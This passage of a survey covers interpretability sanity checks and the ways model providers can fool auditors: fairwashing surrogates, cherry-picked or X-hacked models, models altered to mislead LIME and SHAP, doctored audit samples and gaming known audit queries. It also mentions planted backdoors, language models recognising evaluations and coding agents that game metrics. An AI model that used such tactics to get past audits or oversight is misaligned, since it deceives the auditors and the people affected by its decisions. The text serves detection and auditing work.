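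An analyst can build a control without randomizing everything, for example by resetting one block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained copy of the model. Each control rules out a different alternative, so the analyst should report which one they used. Several need no retraining and little extra compute.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

One neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, so many researchers have avoided interpreting neurons individually. They instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a score measures how well the description predicts which text will activate the feature.

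In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies, particularly with the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. A likely explanation is that even a random network preserves structure already present in the text.

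Features in random networks still tended to respond to only one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The usual scores did not reflect this difference, but a simple measure of how many words activate a feature did. Heap and colleagues say that their result does not show that autoencoders fail on trained models. It does mean that a high average score is poor evidence of learned concepts unless the provider also reports the score for a random network.

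A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. In one version, training could still move each direction up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. This leaves room for some learning, so that version's results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than results from the versions with fully fixed parts.

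Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many an autoencoder recovered. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. That is a serious limitation for safety work, where the feature of interest may be active only in rare circumstances.

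### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often describe together as fragility. They need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of sentences gives a different circuit | Repeat runs, larger samples, corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | Even the best available circuit disagrees with the model on most inputs | Reporting the remaining error and trying another type of explanation |
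| Non-identifiability | Incompatible circuits fit the model equally well | More informative experiments, or reporting every circuit that fits |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can detect a concept, and the analyst reports that the model uses it | Random-network controls and experiments that change the activations |

Non-identifiability is the hardest to fix because collecting more data of the same kind does not help. The paper illustrates it with a very small network whose input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either part is 1, so the network has two routes from input to output, and each is enough by itself.

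If two parts of a network, A and B, are exact copies, an analyst may be unable to tell which one explains the output. The analyst tests each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, and finds that A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves a tie between A and B. No amount of extra data will break the tie, because the two parts are identical.

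If A and B were two routes to an unsafe behaviour, a provider could truthfully report that A reproduces the behaviour with no errors. Yet removing A would not stop the behaviour, because B would still produce it. The analyst can discover this by forcing A to zero in the full network. If only A mattered, the output would then be 0, but it stays at 1 when the input is 1. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that only B matters. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments will expose the alternatives.

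Non-identifiability is also distinct from the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. Circuits may change with each sample because several explanations fit, or because of noise that a better method would remove. In the small network, a search that always broke ties in favour of A would be perfectly stable but still miss half the mechanism.

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by preferring simpler explanations. That often narrows the choice, but analysts could not use simplicity to choose between A and B. Others hold that a network really implements one algorithm. Even if they are right, the analyst still needs evidence to identify it.

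### Individual neurons as an alternative

Work from October and November 2026 suggests that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have an understandable function. He earlier helped find some of the best-known neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

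In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. Roughly 90% of the halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single function, and Cammarata calls the essay reporting them a working hypothesis.

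Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will fire. The paper includes a comparison with random directions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a summary of that paper, testingthewaters (2026) notes that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

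*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what makes a model's neurons fire and what they add to its output. Shone and Dunlap tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires is accurate but does not mention the name, so a reviewer who read only that description would not learn what the neuron adds.

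Given these findings, some kinds of evidence are more reliable than others. A neuron is part of the model, while an autoencoder's features come from a second network that might produce different features if retrained. Two auditors who examine neuron 2,760 in the same layer are looking at the same object, so they can check each other's descriptions directly. They can also switch the neuron off to test what it does, which reduces the risk of claiming more than the measurement supports.

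But a reviewer still has to decide which neurons produced a particular behaviour, which requires running experiments, averaging over inputs and choosing a cutoff. The choice of inputs and settings can affect a list of readable neurons just as it affects a list of edges. Redundancy is also still a problem. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. If unsafe behaviour is similarly spread out, a reviewer could correctly describe a dozen of the neurons behind it and miss others that would sustain it.

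The percentages also describe typical neurons, while a safety reviewer worries about exceptions. A model with a million neurons has two million positive and negative halves, and 2% of those is 40,000. These may be harmless, but a reviewer could not rule out that some of them mattered. testingthewaters also questions whether results on familiar prompts carry over to the unexpected situations where safety problems tend to appear.

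Several researchers are sceptical of Cammarata's broader conclusion. The news report says that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be reasonable, because it is much easier to say what one neuron responds to than to explain how millions of them together produce a decision.

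A safety review may not need a complete explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to decompose whole models and towards nearer-term work, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of particular incidents. For narrow questions like these, an auditor can test a method on models with a planted answer.

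Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that had hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor that makes a model act differently when its input contains a certain trigger. Neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. Neurons also generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

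Testing a method on both planted behaviours and random networks lets an auditor estimate its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, with an interval for each. If a method finds 18 of 20 planted behaviours and reports something in 3 of 20 networks that have none, the intervals would be wide because there are only 20 cases of each kind. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The rates would also apply only to behaviours like the planted ones, and a behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

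## Fairwashing: choosing a favourable explanation or model

Explanations change with the sample, the method and the training run even when everyone is honest. A provider with something to hide can exploit this by producing many explanations, or many models, and showing the auditor the most favourable one, without reporting any incorrect numbers.

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as giving people the false impression that a model respects an ethical value such as fairness. The paper considers a company that expects an audit and keeps using an unfair model, but explains it with a simple surrogate. The company chooses the surrogate because it looks fairer than the model and still matches its predictions for most people.

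### Fidelity and the gap between groups

If *b* is the model, *c* the surrogate and *X* the set of people whose cases the surrogate explains, then

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\bigl(c(x) = b(x)\bigr)$$

The symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 when the two agree about a person and 0 when they don't. The usual measure of unfairness in this research is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

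$$\text{gap}(c) = \bigl|P(c(x)=1 \mid s=1) - P(c(x)=1 \mid s=0)\bigr|$$

Here *s* marks a person's group, such as sex or race, and a decision of 1 is favourable.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried fairwashing a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model's predictions had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. Their best surrogate had a gap of 6 points and gave the same prediction as the model for 91% of people. A separate tool ranked gender as the second most influential feature in the model but the least influential in the surrogate, so the surrogate misrepresented gender's influence as well as the size of the gap. For a model that predicted reoffending, they reduced the apparent racial gap from 17 points to 8, but the surrogate matched the model's predictions for only 75% of people. An auditor who asked for that figure would have good reason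 to reject the explanation.

It was easier to make explanations of single decisions look fair, because the surrogate has to agree with the model about only one person. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 women in the census data who received the unfavourable prediction. For each one, they found a set of rules that gave the same prediction and showed no gap between men and women with similar records.

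### How much a surrogate can hide

In a follow-up, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured the trade-off on four datasets, with four kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. They looked for surrogates that showed less than half of the model's unfairness. Fidelity stayed above these levels in every combination:

| Dataset | Fidelity with unfairness at least halved |
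|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 96% |
| Census income | 92% |
| Credit-card default | 90% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 81% |

The credit-card models had gaps of only two or three points, so that result is less alarming than it looks. The COMPAS models had gaps of 24 to 28 points, and surrogates had to disagree with the models more often to hide half of that. But surrogates trained with no fairness target had only slightly higher fidelity, so an auditor could not have spotted the misleading ones by comparing fidelity.

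Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that an auditor who tested surrogates on new people would miss most cases of fairwashing, because surrogates in the 2021 experiments did almost as well on people they had not been fitted to. Many surrogates also matched other models well. One that agreed with a neural network on about 95% of people in the census data agreed with three other kinds of model on about 93% to 95%. A provider could therefore replace its model and keep using the old surrogate, and a check for a sudden drop in fidelity would often find nothing.

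Some arithmetic shows how little an overall fidelity figure rules out. If *w* is the smaller group's share of the people tested, then

$$\bigl|\text{gap}(b) - \text{gap}(c)\bigr| \le \frac{1 - \text{fidelity}}{w}$$

With two groups of equal size and 95% fidelity, the surrogate's gap can differ from the model's by up to 10 points. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of applicants, the limit is 50 points, because every disagreement could involve applicants in that group. High fidelity therefore gives less assurance about smaller groups. It also gives little assurance when one decision is much more common than the other. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone has 90% fidelity and no gap.

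Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the risk of fairwashing by finding the smallest and largest gaps among surrogates with similar fidelity. That range was wider for the census data than for COMPAS. A wide range gives a provider more room to choose a favourable surrogate, so the auditor should give the surrogate's gap little weight.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of the 500 applicants in group A and 50% of the 500 in group B. The surrogate gives the same answers, except that it approves 50 people in group B whom the model refused.

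| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 300 (60%) | 250 (50%) | Gap of 10 points |
| Approved by the surrogate | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) | No gap |
| Fidelity | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Overall fidelity is high, at 95%, but the figures for each group show that all the disagreements are in group B. The auditor needs enough cases to detect this difference reliably. With 50 people from each group instead of 500, the same pattern would be five disagreements in group B and none in the other group, which is not quite significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.056 on Fisher's exact test).

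Fidelity by group is still not a complete check. If the surrogate wrongly refused 25 people in group A and wrongly approved 25 in group B, each group would have 95% fidelity and the gap would disappear. The auditor should also count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately. In the original example, the surrogate approves 20% of the people the model refused in group B and none of those it refused in group A.

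Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, built a test on this idea. It compares the two groups' error rates, summarises the difference in a single number and flags the surrogate if the number is above a threshold. The threshold can't be zero, because an honest surrogate usually understates the gap too. Let *T* be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and *F* the share of the model's refusals that it approves. If both rates are the same in each group, then

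$$\text{gap}(c) = (T - F) \times \text{gap}(b)$$

An honest surrogate with *T* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.05 would approve 59% of group A and 50% of group B. Its gap would be 9 points instead of 10 only because it is an imperfect copy.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal if the provider knows about the test. Shamsabadi and colleagues studied a COMPAS model with a gap of 21 points. At a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate with no gap could pass. At 0.1, a surrogate needed a gap of at least about 11 points to pass, so even the stricter test would have let the provider hide about half the gap. A lower threshold would also flag more honest surrogates. An auditor could choose a threshold by training several honest surrogates and measuring their scores.

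An auditor can check the gap more simply by counting the model's decisions. Calculating fidelity already requires those decisions for both groups, and they show the 10-point gap without any surrogate. The sample has to represent applicants in general, which a group of people who complained may not. The surrogate is still somewhat useful as an account of the model's reasons, but auditors should not use it to measure outcomes they can count.

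### Plots that look neutral

Graphs can be falsely reassuring in the same way. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw the point for age 18, the software sets every customer's age to 18, leaves the rest of each record unchanged and averages the predictions. Some of the resulting customers could not exist, such as an 18-year-old who has been driving for 30 years.

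Huang and Hooker, researchers in actuarial science and statistics, describe an insurance model that its provider had altered. Its plot for driver age looked neutral, although its predictions for real policyholders still varied with age much as they had before the change. The plot could be flat because it depends partly on predictions for customers who don't exist. This is a weakness of the plot itself, and a reader who saw only the plot would have had no reason to suspect anything.

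Huang and Hooker mainly advise overseers to look at how the model treats real groups of customers, divided by age, location or any other relevant feature. In insurance, a difference in price does not prove discrimination, because young drivers may also make more claims. The auditor would have to compare prices with claims in each group. Huang and Hooker also advise overseers to ask what a plot measures before relying on it, to compare it with other methods and individual cases, and to employ people who can challenge it.

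Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that explanations produced after the fact can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Even if they are right, an explanation can still help an auditor find a problem. For example, a plot that shows prices rising steeply for one group gives the auditor good reason to examine that group's bills, though a flat plot does little to justify skipping that check.

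### Choosing among honestly trained models

The provider can choose the model itself, as well as how to present it. Developers make many reasonable decisions during training, such as how to handle missing data and which type of model to use, and each combination gives a slightly different result.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how much freedom this gives. They picked a reference model for each of four datasets by an ordinary search, as an analyst with no stake in the result might. They then trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and kept those with nearly as good a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome). The table shows the share of people for whom at least one of the kept models reversed the reference model's decision.

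| How much worse the score could be | Home-equity loans | COMPAS | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 25.4% | 1.7% | 41.5% |
| 1% | 12.8% | 38.4% | 4.6% | 48.5% |
| 1%, with four further checks | 9.3% | 22.9% | 3.4% | 35.0% |
| 5% | 61.9% | 75.8% | 18.3% | 68.5% |

The further checks covered how well the model ranks people, whether its probabilities are accurate, and whether it treats groups less equally than the reference model does. They helped, but a third of decisions in the German credit data were still reversible.

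These percentages count each person separately, and no single model reversed all the decisions. The small datasets had the highest percentages at the stricter tolerances. The German credit data left only 200 people for comparing models, which is probably too few to tell a 1% difference in score from chance. A provider with little data can therefore truthfully call many different models equally good.

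The choice of model can change an overall estimate as well as a single decision. Chou and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. The reference model's estimate was 32%. Estimates from models scoring within 1% of it ranged from −11% to 48%, and those from models that also passed the further checks ranged from 1% to 32%. A company facing a lawsuit over its emissions would have reason to present the model with the lowest estimate, and readers could not tell from that model's confidence interval that the others existed.

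One proposed remedy is Reconcile, an algorithm that uses recorded outcomes to correct whichever of two disagreeing models is further off. It settled most disagreements in the reference model's favour, but it worked less well when the competing model was chosen to make a reversed decision survive. For COMPAS defendants, the reversed decision survived in 31% of cases when Chou and colleagues chose the competing model this way, compared with 7.5% when they drew one at random.

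### Searching for the right explanation

A provider may care more about the explanation than about the decisions. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) define X-hacking as searching through accurate models until one has the explanation the analyst wants. They compare it to *p*-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and publishes only one with a significant result.

Researchers trained a standard model on each of 23 datasets, used SHAP to find its most important feature, and ran automated software for an hour to search for more accurate models. They then checked whether that feature was still among the top three in the more accurate models. In about a third of the datasets, it was in the top three for all of them. In another third, it was outside the top three for nearly all of them. The standard model was unusual in that last group, so an auditor who treated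 the feature's absence from the top three as a sign of cheating would accuse honest providers.

A search that targeted the explanation as well as accuracy was faster. It found a model that demoted the top feature in 15 of the 23 datasets within an hour, and in 14 of them within six minutes. When Sharma and colleagues extended the search to the top four features in each dataset, every attempt over 12 hours failed to demote 20 of the 92 features.

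Simulations suggest that a feature's importance is hard to manipulate through the choice of model when the feature has no substitute. A model can rely on one correlated feature in place of another, as happens with retraining, but it can't stay accurate if it ignores information that only one feature carries.

Sampling error may also explain part of the effect. Sharma and colleagues calculated each model's SHAP values from 100 cases and 50 reference cases, and a search for the lowest value tends to pick models whose error happened to be favourable. An auditor who recalculates the attributions on a larger, fresh sample would remove this error, but not the part of the effect that comes from real differences between models.

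Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this outside an experiment. It would be hard to detect, because the chosen model is an ordinary one and its explanation is accurate. They propose that the auditor train many plausible models and see where the provider's explanation falls among them. Suppose postcode is one of the top three features in 188 of 200 such models, but not in the other 12 or in the provider's model. The auditor would then have a reason to ask how the provider chose its model, but an honest provider would choose one like it about 6% of the time. The result also depends on whether the auditor's 200 models resemble those a competent developer would have tried.

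### What each level of disclosure reveals

Chou and colleagues set out what an auditor can learn about selection from four levels of access, each of which includes the ones before it:

- **Documentation and outputs.** The provider can truthfully describe the search in general terms, such as "we compared several models", so the auditor learns nothing about why it chose this one.
- **Testing the model with chosen inputs.** The model gives consistent answers, because it is a normal model.
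- **Training data and code.** The auditor can retrain the model and get the same result. The provider has no need to hand over the code for the models it discarded.
- **Pre-registration.** The provider has recorded its plan for the search in advance, so the auditor can check whether the plan leads to this model.

Only pre-registration exposes the selection. A provider can also edit a trained model directly, reversing almost any single decision with little loss of measured accuracy. Testing from outside would miss the edit, but unlike the selection, it would be visible in the training data and code. The scheme assumes that providers avoid outright lies for fear of penalties. Some may lie anyway, and *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing (2023)* tests for systems that answer an auditor differently from other users by checking their answers against a second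 source.

A useful plan would name the data, the types of model, the range of settings, the number of training runs and the rule for choosing the final model. Sharma and colleagues note that such a plan works only if it covers everything the software might try. If it leaves data cleaning open, the provider can clean the data in different ways and keep the most favourable result.

The provider could also run the search in private and then register the plan that leads to its preferred model, and the date on the plan would not show this. The auditor can make this tactic harder by choosing the random seed after registration, or by requiring the provider to train on data that arrived after registration.

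Pre-registration suits a single analysis, such as expert evidence in court, and US regulators already require it for the statistics in drug trials. It is less suitable for products that developers keep changing. For those, Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated copies of every model, so that a customer who contests a refusal gets an answer about the model that produced the refusal. They also suggest committing to a public, general-purpose model with few settings to adjust. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found none that requires pre-registration.

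Selection can be unintentional. Chou and colleagues point out that a coding agent told to improve some measure may search through models until one scores well, without the developer noticing. Automated searches often log every model they try, and an auditor with the full log can see how many alternatives there were and how their explanations differed.

### When choosing is legitimate

Choosing among equally accurate models can also make decisions fairer, and other researchers have proposed methods for doing so. If a lender must choose one of 100 equally accurate models with gaps between groups of 4 to 12 points, deliberately picking the 4-point model seems better than happening to pick a 12-point one. A rule against all selection would prevent the lender from making that deliberate choice.

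Choosing a favourable model differs from fairwashing mainly because it changes what happens to people. A lender that deploys the 4-point model instead of the 12-point model approves different applicants, whereas deploying the 12-point model and showing the auditor a surrogate with a 4-point gap changes only the auditor's opinion.

X-hacking is less clear-cut, because the provider may use the model it selected. If so, it is true that this model gives little weight to postcode, but the statement is misleading if the provider presents it as a fact about borrowers when equally good models give postcode a lot of weight. It also misleads if the model gets the same information from another feature, so that people in poor areas fare no better than before. The auditor can check for this second problem by comparing decisions across areas.

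Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap can exaggerate its fairness even when the lender means well. Suppose all 100 models have a true gap of 10 points, and the lender measures each on 500 people per group. Each measurement has a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be about 2 points, and the lender would believe it had nearly eliminated the gap. In practice the understatement would be smaller, because models tested on the same people have similar measurement errors. The lender can correct for it by measuring the chosen model again on people whose data were not used to choose it.

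A lender with a legitimate reason for its choice of model can safely state the reason, report how many models it compared and show the range of their results. This information supports the lender's case if it chose the model to get the smallest gap, but if it chose the model to keep postcode out of the explanation, the auditor would see that most of the other models relied on postcode.

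## Models altered to mislead explainers, and tests that detect it

Choosing a convenient model from many accurate ones leaves the provider with an ordinary model. A provider can also alter its model so that customers get the same decisions as before but an explainer gives a misleading account of them. Experiments in 2019 and 2020 exposed the problem:

- In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues altered models that judged real defendants by race, and neither explainer then named race as the most important feature.
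- Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered image classifiers so that their gradient-based explanations changed greatly while their accuracy hardly changed.
- Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) altered the images instead of the model, and changes too small to see transformed the explanations, as Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues note in *SHLIME* (2025).
- Anders and colleagues (2020) proved that two models can behave identically on realistic data and still have very different gradient-based explanations.

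### The weakness these experiments share

Explanations depend on how a model behaves on inputs that never come up in ordinary use. When applied to a lender's model, for example, LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots all run it partly on made-up applicants who could not exist. The lender's accuracy figures and customer complaints cover only real applicants. Nothing in ordinary use limits the model's output for impossible applicants, so two models can agree about every real one and still have different attributions. Gradients have the same weakness because they measure the model's response to changes that rarely occur in real data, such as one pixel of a photograph brightening by itself.

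Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations cannot certify fairness, and they cite the proof by Anders and colleagues as one reason. But an auditor who can run the model, and not just read its explanations, can look for signs that it treats an explainer's inputs differently from real ones.

Some researchers have tried to fix the explainers by giving them more realistic inputs. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes a version of SHAP that takes its reference data from similar cases, and a version of LIME in which an expert rules out impossible combinations. Both reduced the effect of the 2019 alterations. But realistic inputs can cause a different problem: when SHAP used matching people in the removals job example, it credited a feature that the model ignored.

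### Comparing a model's behaviour on real and artificial inputs

Carmichael and Scheirer's test relies on the fact that a model usually gives similar people similar decisions. The auditor collects real cases and the model's decisions on them. For any new input, the auditor finds the 15 nearest real cases and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

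Here *d*_same is the distance to the neighbours that got the same decision as the new input, and *d*_other is the distance to those that got a different one. The experiments used the furthest neighbour of each kind. If the model refuses an applicant whose refused neighbours are at a distance of 1 and whose approved neighbours are at 3, the score is 3/4. If the model had approved the same applicant, the score would have been 1/4, which would suggest that the decision was inconsistent with those for the most similar applicants.

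The auditor scores a set of real cases and a set of the explainer's artificial inputs, then compares the two score distributions. The test statistic is essentially the average score on the real cases minus the average on the artificial ones. A large difference suggests that the model behaves unusually when an explainer runs it.

Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on COMPAS, the German credit data, and a dataset on crime in US communities. The unaltered models in the table were also biased, but had no mechanism for hiding it.

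| | LIME, unaltered | LIME, altered | SHAP, unaltered | SHAP, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 would have caught every altered model without a false alarm, but with LIME the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. LIME's inputs are less realistic, so even an unaltered model can look odd on them. The standard deviation between reruns was about 0.01, so a rerun could easily have reversed the order of the unaltered COMPAS model and the altered crime models. An auditor who had to set the LIME threshold in advance would probably have made mistakes.

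The test was also tried on very few models. For each explainer, it caught all five altered models and raised no false alarms on the three unaltered ones. Even if these were a random sample of the models an auditor might meet, the 95% interval would run from 48% to 100% for the detection rate and from 0% to 71% for the false-alarm rate. The models were simple rules that used one or two features, and a realistic credit model might treat neighbouring applicants less consistently.

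The same scores can help repair an explanation. The explainer discards artificial inputs with low scores and draws new ones until it has enough. On COMPAS, this returned race to the leading features. It helped less with one altered model on the crime data, which the test still flagged. For that model, LIME ranked the sensitive feature second more often but still did not rank it first.

A positive result does not show why the model behaves as it does. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that a provider may answer strange queries differently to protect customers' privacy or to stop competitors from copying the model.

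A provider that knows about the test can defeat it in several ways. For example, it may notice a run of queries about near-identical people and answer them all innocuously. The auditor can make this harder by mixing queries about many different people and sending them slowly. Carmichael and Scheirer found that about 1,000 artificial inputs gave a stable result, far fewer than the millions that explaining every test case would produce. But they did not test models that mislead the explainer only occasionally, and they cite earlier work showing that infrequent manipulation is hard to detect.

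The test also compares the model only with itself. If the provider realises it is being audited and uses a fairer model for every query, the real and artificial inputs will get consistent answers. The auditor can detect the switch only with some independent knowledge of what ordinary customers receive.

### Combining two explainers

Chauhan and colleagues tested whether two explainers together are harder to mislead than one. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME attribution by its SHAP attribution. They first repeated the 2019 experiment on COMPAS and got nearly identical results. LIME failed abruptly, but only when the models could distinguish its inputs from real data very accurately. SHAP began to fail at a lower accuracy and got worse more gradually.

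SHLIME combined some of the strengths of both. It named race as the top feature more than 80% of the time until the models' F1 score for spotting artificial inputs reached about 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts both misses and false alarms. Above that score, SHLIME's performance declined, but less suddenly than LIME's.

This is weak evidence that SHLIME would work in an audit, because the provider in the experiment did not know about SHLIME. Chauhan and colleagues tested it only on models designed to mislead LIME or SHAP separately, and they say that a fair comparison would need models designed to mislead the combination. Multiplying the two attributions may even make it easier for a provider to hide a feature. If race has an attribution of 0.30 in LIME and zero in SHAP, the product is zero, so the provider needs to mislead only one explainer completely. Two negative attributions also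 multiply to a positive one. An auditor would learn more by reporting the two results side by side and investigating any large difference, although LIME and SHAP results also differ for models that were not altered to mislead them.

### Tests for doctored audit samples

A provider can mislead an auditor without altering its model by choosing which cases to submit. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studied audits in which the provider submits a sample of its records and the auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio. This is the favourable-decision rate of the worse-treated group divided by that of the better-treated group. Regulators often want it to be at least 0.8.

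A supervisor with access to all the records can check whether the submitted sample is representative by measuring how far it is from the full data, then doing the same for many random samples of the same size. If the submitted sample is further away than 95% of the random ones, the supervisor rejects it. Lafargue and colleagues used seven tests, most of this type, with different measures of distance. The table shows the highest ratio that any doctored sample reached while passing all seven.

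| Data | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Larger samples left less room for deception in every dataset. The 10% samples contained 500 records for Adult and 2,000 for the others. Where the true ratio was very low, a sample that reached 0.8 usually had to differ so much from the full data that the tests rejected it. The fraud data were an exception because only about 1% of cases are positive. A sample of 2,000 has about 20 positive cases, so replacing a few can change the ratio greatly.

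Lafargue and colleagues drew 100 samples for each setting and reported the best one that passed, so the table shows what a persistent provider could achieve. It does not estimate the tests' power, which is the chance of catching a single doctored sample. Honest providers can also fail the tests. If seven independent tests each wrongly reject 5% of random samples, about 30% of honest providers would fail at least one. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap, but a supervisor who rejects a sample if it fails any one test should calculate it.

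Lafargue and colleagues assume that the provider knows which tests the supervisor will use. They consider this realistic because the law may require disclosure. A provider without that knowledge could not tell which samples would pass. Combining different tests helped, since some doctored samples that passed one test clearly failed another, but carefully prepared samples could still pass them all.

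A supervisor who holds the full data can more simply calculate the ratio from all the records. The tests are then mainly useful for showing that the provider submitted a misleading sample. If nobody outside the provider can have the full data, the auditor should at least choose the sample, for example by picking record numbers at random from a list that the provider fixed beforehand.

### When the provider knows the questions

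Reuters reported in 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta sought to make problem advertisements less "discoverable" for Japanese regulators (version in Carrier Management, 2025). The case involved neither an explainer nor an altered model. The regulators were concerned about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would force it to verify advertisers' identities. The regulators searched for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the report, saying that Meta identified the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found.

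Meta disputes that this was deceptive. Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters* quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, who said that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half. The deletions did remove real scams, but once Meta was cleaning up the results of particular searches, regulators could no longer tell from those searches how common scams were elsewhere on the platform.

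Similar problems can arise in any audit whose questions the provider can identify, and some language models can recognise an evaluation without help from their developers. In an audit of decisions, a provider may need very few false answers to pass. Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by six percentage points and the limit is five. If the auditor asks about 200 applicants from each group, each false answer can move one group's rate by half a point, so two can bring the gap down to the limit. If the auditor asked about only 40 applicants from one of the groups, one false answer about that group would be enough.

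The auditor can protect against this by including check queries, which are questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor includes *k* check queries, Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching at least one change as

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where *q* is the probability that the provider cannot tell a check query from the others. With 50 perfectly disguised check queries, *q* is 1 and the chance of catching two changes among 400 answers is about 22%. If the provider changed 40 answers, enough to hide a gap of 20 points, the chance would be over 99%. Check queries are therefore good at exposing large deceptions but poor at exposing a lender that is just over the limit.

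The formula treats the check queries as independent draws, which slightly understates the chance of detection when they make up much of the audit. With an exact count, a 95% chance of catching at least one of two changed answers would require 311 check queries among the 400. An auditor would have to know the true answers to all 311 beforehand, and would then have little need for the provider's answers.

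### Hiding the questions in a larger set

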